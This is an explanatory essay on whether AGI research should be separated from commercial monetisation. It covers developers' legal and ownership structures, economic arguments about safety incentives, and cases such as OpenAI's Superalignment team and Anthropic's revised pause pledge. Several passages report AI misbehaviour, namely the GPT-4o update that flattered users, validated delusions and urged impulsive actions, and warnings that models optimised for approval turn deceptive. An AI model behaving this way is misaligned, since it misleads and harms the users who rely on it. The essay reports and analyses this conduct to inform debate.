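# Should AGI research be separated from commercial monetisation?

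## What would it mean to separate AGI research from making money?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A few organisations are trying to build it, and nearly all of them are companies that sell AI products and take money from investors who expect a profit. Critics argue that the need to earn money conflicts with building AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. They have proposed, and in several cases tried, ways to separate the research from commerce. Defenders reply that sales pay for far more research than donors could, and that customers find faults a closed laboratory would miss.

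Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Monetisation means earning money from these models by selling products, access or shares in the developer. The definition includes share sales because they can bring in more money than customers do. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports that its revenue from customers had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by the middle of 2026.

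AGI is a much looser term. OpenAI's founding statement (2015) described systems that would match people on "virtually every intellectual task". In September 2026 the company announced that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports. Under an earlier agreement, AGI meant whatever OpenAI's board declared it to be, and the declaration would have ended Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. Microsoft therefore stood to lose a great deal from the board's decision. Any rule meant to take effect "once AGI arrives" has a similar weakness, because whoever decides that it has arrived may well have a stake in the answer.

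### Four meanings of separation

Separation is any arrangement that stops commercial interests from deciding the course of AGI research. People who call for it can mean quite different arrangements.

People who call for separation may be thinking of who pays for the research. If donors or a government fund it, nobody has to sell anything to keep it going. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to work on safer AI designs, runs on donations.

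Or they may care less about where the money comes from than about who has the final say. A developer can sell products and take investors' money while a body with a public purpose chooses its directors. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the company that sells ChatGPT and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation still gains financially when the company does, although no private owner receives that money. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

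Some proposals would place research and products in different organisations, so that the people who train the models have no product launch deadlines to meet. Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known laboratory with nothing to sell. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that it still had no product when the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in it in July 2026. But a month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a product could be near.

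Finally, the law can restrict what a profit-seeking developer does without changing who owns it. In the United States, for example, a drug company can operate for profit but cannot sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it. The US government intervened similarly in AI in 2026, though by request rather than under a standing rule. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners", to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Neither intervention applied to the companies' owners or investors.

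A developer can be separate in one of these respects and not in another. Safe Superintelligence has kept its research away from products, but its money comes from investors, who presumably want a return. At Anthropic, funding and control are partly separate. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, in a class of shares with no vote on general matters. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, however, and they could influence the company through contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

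### Three legal forms

In an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect the directors, who have a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf (a fiduciary duty). American courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so a board may delay a product or spend heavily on safety if it can plausibly connect the choice to the company's long-run value. But it may lose in court if it openly disregards that value. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose controlling shareholders said they wanted to protect its culture of community service. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not justify the defence by a policy of not maximising the corporation's value for shareholders.

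A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and in the United States state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing that duty. A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus and even own a company, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who run it, beyond reasonable salaries. This rule, called the non-distribution constraint, gives donors some reason to trust an organisation whose work they cannot inspect, because the people who run it cannot keep any profit made by cutting corners. The constraint also makes it harder to raise the billions of dollars that training frontier models costs. A nonprofit cannot sell investors a share of its future profits, so it has to rely on gifts, loans and earned income.

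A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors weigh: the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. MoneyWeek overstates this duty when it describes Anthropic as a company that "prioritises its purpose", because nothing in Anthropic's description of the duty ranks the purpose above shareholders' interests. PBC status alone also doesn't take the election of directors away from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and each has added a separate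 body to choose directors. How well the balancing duty protects the public benefit when shareholders object is harder to judge and depends on the details of Delaware law.

### Who controls the main developers

Two companies with the same legal form can have very different people choosing their boards. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, and Hiscott and colleagues call it SpaceXAI in their account of its latest Grok model. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation under Texas law. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk controls that class.

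The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Who appoints the board | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Subscriptions, sales of access to models, investors |
| Anthropic | PBC, on the stock market since November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; a shareholder vote in which the founders hold 50.1% elects three | Business customers, share sales |
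| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; its founders hold shares with extra votes | Alphabet's income, chiefly from advertising |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | SpaceX's satellite internet and launch businesses, share sales |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Advertising |
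| Moonshot | For-profit company in Beijing | Shareholders | Investors, subscriptions, sales of access to models |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit company | Shareholders | Investors |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | The nonprofit itself, which has no shareholders | Donations |

Only LawZero has no customers or investors to satisfy, and it is a small research group that does not train models to compete with the others'.

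The column on boards is less uniform. In several of these companies the founders, rather than outside investors, hold the votes. Musk was due to control more than 82% of the votes in SpaceX when it went public in June 2026, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). That may change again, because the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, the car maker Musk also runs, formed committees in October to explore a merger, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*.

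Shares with unequal votes have become common well beyond AI. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg (2026) cites these figures, from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic also has more than one class, and it warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on.

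Founders with secure votes can refuse investors who want a product sooner, but they have a financial interest of their own. By Lichtenberg's count, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. By contrast, Anthropic states that the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, hold no equity and take no share of the profits. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

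### How the question arose

When OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, it gave the best-known statement of the idea that a laboratory should pursue human-level AI without having to make money. It said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", because research "free from financial obligations" could better focus on a positive human impact. The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its self-interest. They meant OpenAI to become that institution. It would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

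The money was to come from donors, including the co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel. Two companies, Amazon Web Services and Infosys, were also donors, so the early OpenAI was a little closer to commerce than its language implies. The funders committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

The wording of OpenAI's announcement has since changed. OpenAI's web page now gives the founders' hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, which the Future of Life Institute published on the day of the announcement, has "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible". The phrase about financial return appeared in OpenAI's official filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed.

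OpenAI's founders argued that researchers with no financial obligations would make better choices for humanity, and that donations would be enough to keep those researchers at the front of the field. OpenAI gave up the claim about donations first. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, explaining that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that by the filing for 2024, OpenAI's mission had shrunk to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return.

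## Why might the pursuit of profit conflict with building AGI safely?

OpenAI's founding announcement said little about how a need for profit would lead a laboratory to make bad decisions. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) gave a fuller account when discussing laboratories that would defend people against AI systems beyond human control. Bengio accepted that a for-profit laboratory could probably raise money faster than a nonprofit. But its investors would expect rising revenues and push for a larger market share, and the laboratory might then "sacrifice safety to some extent". Several arguments support that conclusion, and some are stronger than others.

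### Losses that owners do not bear

Shareholders and the directors they elect decide how much a company spends on precautions. The most that shareholders can lose is the value of their shares, but everybody else could lose far more in an AGI disaster. Economists call losses that fall on people other than the decision-makers externalities.

Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion, and that an accident with its most powerful model would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of harm to the world, roughly a year of global output. Extra tests costing $50 billion would cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 billion to the owners (1% of $1 trillion) and $1 trillion to society (1% of $100 trillion). A company that maximises its own value will therefore not run the tests, although society would gain twenty times what they cost.

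The same company would pay for tests that cost $5 billion. So by this argument, a company would do some safety work, but too little, and the shortfall would grow the further the possible harm exceeds the company's value.

The example leaves out some of what owners could lose. They would live through the disaster themselves, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of other companies would see those fall too. This narrows the gap, but probably not by much, because each investor bears a tiny part of a worldwide harm and keeps the whole profit on their own shares. The example also leaves out people who would gain from faster progress. If extra testing makes patients wait a year longer for a cure, that harm also falls outside the company and should be counted in the total for society.

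Some of the harm would fall on rival developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much computing power to spend on improving their systems' capabilities. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three, so each laboratory ignores about two thirds of the expected loss its haste imposes on the group. Gan compares the resulting race with a common rule that sets one pace for all three. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, ignoring rivals' losses explains about a third of the difference in risk on average, and the contest to arrive first explains the rest. If the chance is 25%, ignoring rivals' losses explains more than half. These shares may not carry over to real companies, because the inputs come from an illustrative scenario. The common rule also serves only the laboratories'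 joint interest. The model leaves out losses to everyone else, which make up nearly all the harm in the trillion-dollar example.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Accidents can cost a company customers, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agency has reason to train the model further on its own data or pay the provider for a safer one. In the model, competition generally leads such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. However, the provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps all its customers and it recovers only part of the benefit in fees.

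Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the mechanism would probably work badly for them. It relies on accidents that are frequent enough for customers to notice and minor enough for the seller to learn from them. It also requires customers to be able to judge safety. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven record, while buyers of AI struggle to evaluate its safety and may choose on features and performance. The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that developers may race even when a disaster would end their own profits.

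Courts can make a company's owners bear some of the cost of the harm it causes. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, meaning that the developer pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. This could work well for moderately large accidents. If an accident would do $200 billion of harm, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $2 billion both to society and to a trillion-dollar company that expects to pay in full.

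But no court could collect $100 trillion from that company. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. Even large firms can be judgment-proof, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that such defendants take too little care.

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy. An insurer that prices by risk charges a careful developer less, so precautions save the developer money every year. The law has to require the policy, because a company has no reason to insure itself against claims that it could never pay. If the law required $10 trillion of cover, the tests in the example would lower a fair premium by about $100 billion, so the company would pay $50 billion for them.

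Insurers probably could not honour a policy of that size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a scheme in which frontier developers would insure one another through a jointly owned nonprofit insurer. Insurers could also pass part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead expand punitive damages, so that a company whose smaller accident nearly became a catastrophe would pay for having risked the catastrophe. If a near-miss had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming the $100 trillion disaster, the damages would be $100 billion, which a trillion-dollar company could pay. But a court would have to estimate that probability, and the plan does nothing if the catastrophe comes without a near-miss first. Other scholars want to limit or bar punitive damages.

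### Revenue is easier to measure than safety

Even a developer whose owners sincerely want safety can count its revenue every day but cannot count the disasters its precautions prevented. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what an employer should do when it wants several kinds of work but can measure only some of them. They began with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Tests can also lead teachers to cheat, as in 1989, when a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

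Suppose that a developer's staff divide their time between features that bring in revenue and tests that make accidents less likely, and that managers can measure only the revenue work. If they measure it accurately, the best bonus for it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here α is the bonus for each extra hour of revenue work, B₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, and B₂ is what an hour of safety work is worth. The C terms describe how tiring the staff find the work, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety work they give up for each extra hour on revenue. Suppose an hour of revenue work is worth $300, an hour of safety work is worth $500, and each extra hour on revenue displaces half an hour of safety work. The bonus should then be $300 minus half of $500, or $50. If each extra hour displaces six tenths of an hour or more, the employer should pay no bonus.

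Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer can measure part of their output well. This explanation depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption about safety researchers. Fast-food chains appeared to fit the theory. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no incentive pay, perhaps because the company did not want them to chase sales and neglect the business's long-term value.

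AI companies tend to pay staff partly in shares, whose price depends on expected profits. OpenAI gave competition over this kind of pay as a reason to change its structure, complaining in a court filing that all of its significant competitors could offer employees conventional shares. The filing is quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control.

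Such rewards do more damage when safety and revenue compete for the same hours. When the two support each other, the ratio in the formula is negative and a bonus for revenue also increases safety. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models more useful to customers and also teaches them to avoid causing harm. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model that developers optimise too far for human approval can become deceptive or sycophantic. Presumably, a flattering model may still sell well.

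Better ways to measure safety would also help. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

A nonprofit could have the same problem if it promoted researchers for their benchmark scores. Besides flat pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. This is a reason to keep safety researchers out of product teams, but a company can do that without changing its owners.

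### Replacing workers or helping them

Profit may also influence the kind of AI that companies build. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of AGI until people know how to make it safe. He argues that companies pursue AGI because it can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers". Wages make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so a company that captured even a fraction of them would earn trillions. He thinks companies expect customers to pay thousands of dollars a year for a system that does an employee's job, but not for a tool that makes the employee more productive.

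He instead favours "Tool AI", which can be powerful but leaves important decisions to people. If such a system does act alone, its makers must be able to guarantee limits on what it does. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number. Bengio similarly argued two years earlier that an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

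Aguirre offers no data on what customers will pay. Companies can clearly make money from tools, and he agrees, predicting in the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep The Future Human that Tool AI would still be "an enormous industry". His claim is therefore that replacement would be more profitable than tools. That argument would be much weaker if the law blocked the more profitable option.

Profit also doesn't easily explain why researchers first pursued general AI. Aguirre himself says they have aimed at it since the field began, when most were academics who wanted to understand intelligence. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it adopted the goal. A laboratory without investors would have one less reason to prefer autonomous systems, but somebody would still have to decide to build tools instead.

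### Findings that stay inside the company

Competing companies have a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Bengio argues that this secrecy slows everyone's work on defences against dangerous AI. It also creates what he calls a single point of failure. If one laboratory makes an important advance in secret and then loses control of the resulting system, nobody else will have an AI strong enough to counter it.

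However, his own plan involves a lot of secrecy. He would share defensive methods within a network of nonprofit laboratories but otherwise keep them confidential, so that criminals or a hostile AI could not study them. He opposes letting commercial advantage decide who learns of a discovery.

Secrecy also encourages racing, because it lets a developer keep a lead. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every advance in capability immediately would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, as Gan points out, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and publication also informs foreign rivals.

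A company has less to lose by publishing safety findings, and experts have long favoured more openness about them. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for their views on 50 practices (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Nobody disagreed that developers should share information about security threats or publish their strategies for keeping AI systems safe. Support was weakest for telling other laboratories before releasing a powerful model.

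The survey records opinion at an early stage. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, probably favouring experts they already knew, and suspected that the abstract wording of the practices had raised agreement. Respondents from AI companies endorsed the practices more strongly than academics did, which suggests indifference among staff was not the main obstacle.

People at an accompanying workshop raised the more practical concern that someone may use a laboratory's disclosure of a risk against it in court. Stronger liability could therefore make owners more careful but also make their companies more secretive. Nearly three years after the survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers still had limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

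### Who receives the gains

Even if AGI were perfectly safe, people would still disagree about who should own it. *Not for Private Gain* warned that OpenAI's plan could transfer vast wealth from the public to shareholders, because investors might receive profits that the existing structure reserved for the nonprofit. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and former OpenAI employees, also expected the company and its investors to own AGI itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once shared this concern. The signatories quoted him as saying in 2020 that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach. He said this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

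Governments could redistribute much of the money from AI without changing who does the research. Keep The Future Human suggests taxing AI companies and putting part of the proceeds into a public fund, which would buy shares in those companies and pay dividends to citizens.

Power is harder to share out afterwards. Bengio fears that a few people in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history, but those people need not be shareholders. He also worries about governments, and about licensing rules that would leave the most dangerous systems to a handful of laboratories, whoever owned them. *Not for Private Gain* accepts in a footnote that a company could in principle build AGI responsibly. Its complaint is that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from the promise.

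### Motives that would remain

Altman was thinking about a race to build AI before OpenAI existed, and his reason to hurry did not depend on selling anything. In a May 2015 email, which the signatories also quoted, he wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

States also have reasons to pursue AGI. According to Aguirre, military and intelligence leaders see it as potentially the most important change in warfare since nuclear weapons, and they fear that the first country to build it could gain a lead nobody could overcome. He also describes idealists who hope to cure diseases or reverse ageing, and he suspects that a desire for power lies behind much of the race. Bengio warns that a government paying for research may want to use it against other countries or its own political opponents, so he wants his defensive laboratories to be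 independent of governments as well as companies, even though most of their money would be public. He also admits that scientists like himself find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm, which would be just as true of researchers at a nonprofit.

Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey of experts listed 50 practices, none of which concerned profit, but several respondents raised it when asked what was missing. They suggested that laboratories adopt structures that let them give up profit for the good of society, and protect themselves against lawsuits for doing so. People at the workshop named some commercial obstacles, such as the worry that a laboratory would accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals did the same. They also named the belief that "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will", which could motivate a charity or a government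 just as strongly.

Prestige and fear of a foreign rival might still drive a race to build AGI without the pursuit of profit, but the race might be slower. According to Aguirre, private investment in AI overtook public investment around 2018 and 2019 and has since far outgrown it. A laboratory that wasn't seeking profit would have to persuade donors or a legislature to pay for its computers.

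## What does the record show about commercial pressure inside AI companies?

If the need for revenue makes a developer less careful, the effect should appear in how it divides its scarcest resource, computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years, a promise that outsiders could try to check.

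OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

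The promise was vaguer than it looked. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a share of its total that shrank as it bought more. One of Kahn's sources said managers never told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years or most of the 20% in the fourth. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so other teams' work might have counted. On July 31, 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it would keep the promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the 20% in the letter was for safety-related research over several years. Without figures for what each team used, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the promise in this looser form.

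Office politics could explain some of the shortage. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after that, because the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. But one source said the team had trouble getting chips from the start. Kahn did not report who got the chips instead. Diverting them to serve ChatGPT's customers would be a clear case of commercial pressure, but a nonprofit that wanted to stay ahead might also have diverted them to train its next model.

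OpenAI's leaders may also have disagreed with the team about the science. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI moved the team's remaining researchers into its main research group. Holmes saw a case for the move in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

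Politics and scientific disagreement are less plausible explanations for several team closures than for one. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from autumn 2026, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of them, testified in May 2026 that she had watched the company become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI offered her team a chance to find other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She was a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owns a competitor (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is consistent with Leike's, but neither could show how much safety research OpenAI did in total before and after the changes.

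### Flattery and advertising in ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people excessively. It was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on training that focused too much on short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up, according to a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that this signal weakened the influence of others used in training. OpenAI had asked its testers to judge tone and style without telling them to look for flattery. Some of them felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which compare how different groups of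 users respond to different versions, and the results were good enough to persuade the company to launch.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the Times account, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says that users came back more often to a version labelled "HH", and that management approved it for the sake of engagement even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The managers had also had some earlier warning in March, when Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's version of the Times article, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users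 lost touch with reality* (2025).

The two accounts differ on how clearly managers saw the risk, but they agree that OpenAI gave more weight to a metric than to staff judgement. OpenAI could count return visits, and the only opposing evidence was the opinion of some staff who had tried the model. This is very close to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

It is less clear whether OpenAI chose HH for profit. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so a return visit brings in no money by itself. A charity that judged its success by how many people it helped might have chosen HH too. Still, a company needs a large and loyal audience before it can sell subscriptions or advertising, so a commercial motive is plausible. Defenders of the market can point out that users' complaints got the update withdrawn within days. Complaints were less effective against milder flattery. The Decoder notes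 that the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

Advertising ties a company's income more closely to its users' attention. In 2024 Altman called advertisements a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced it would test them in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It argued that the income would let more people use ChatGPT for little or nothing. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the following month and argued in the New York Times that the company was creating strong incentives to break its own rules, as she thought Facebook had done.

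OpenAI itself presented advertising as a way to pay for the service, so the influence of money isn't in dispute here. The predicted harm is that if OpenAI again had to choose between a version that users return to and one its staff think is healthier, choosing the healthier one would now also cost it advertising income.

### Research that Google DeepMind holds back

The Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025) that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about extra layers of approval and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. In 2017, Google had published the design of the transformer, on which ChatGPT and its rivals run. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing such a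 paper now. Google DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Of these cases, this one has the most direct commercial explanation. The researchers said the company wanted to keep discoveries from competitors and had become more interested in products. The effect on safety depends on what the company holds back. Delaying a paper on making models more capable could slow rivals, which some people who worry about AGI would welcome. But one researcher said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad beside OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers and regulators need such findings, and a seller has an obvious reason to suppress them. A government laboratory might well publish even less, though presumably for reasons of national security.

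### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or release if a model's abilities outran the safeguards the policy required. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, no longer commits the company to a pause regardless of what other developers do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describe the new commitment as "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

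The old promise had been weaker than many people assumed, because since October 2024 the policy had let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The new version kept or added other commitments, including published risk reports with some outside review. The reviewers who criticised the change still gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, the highest grade among the nine frameworks they assessed.

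Anthropic said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone, and denied that the company had given in to market incentives. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors that same month. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, though it naturally led people to suspect one.

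Kaplan's argument would appeal as much to a charity worried about less careful rivals as to a company. Competition also seems to have influenced developers with quite different owners. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and some of the new wording depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. But these three companies and Kaplan's all sell AI products or use them to support other sales, so their retreat cannot show whether a laboratory with no customers would have kept its pledges.

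### Revenue and capital that companies gave up

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, although it could have sold it to anyone. The aim was to let those organisations find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks for them, at a cost as low as $50 a run.

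In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore at least partly real. The restriction may still have helped Anthropic commercially. It impressed large companies that buy security software, and it saved computing power that a general release would have used. Anthropic also gave up general sales for only a fairly short time. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

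Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, objecting to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The contract was small beside the company's other revenue, but the Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also endangered its sales to defence contractors. This is better evidence than the Mythos case because the cost went beyond the contract and Anthropic could not be sure that other customers would reward its refusal. Anthropic's military involvement continued, and the index's reviewers criticised it as "questionable".

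The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, less than two weeks after release. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and users can strip out safeguards added late in training, so removing the material beforehand was one of the few precautions likely to last. Nobody has estimated what the removal cost Moonshot in sales. It may have cost very little, because few buyers choose a general-purpose model for its ability to attack computers.

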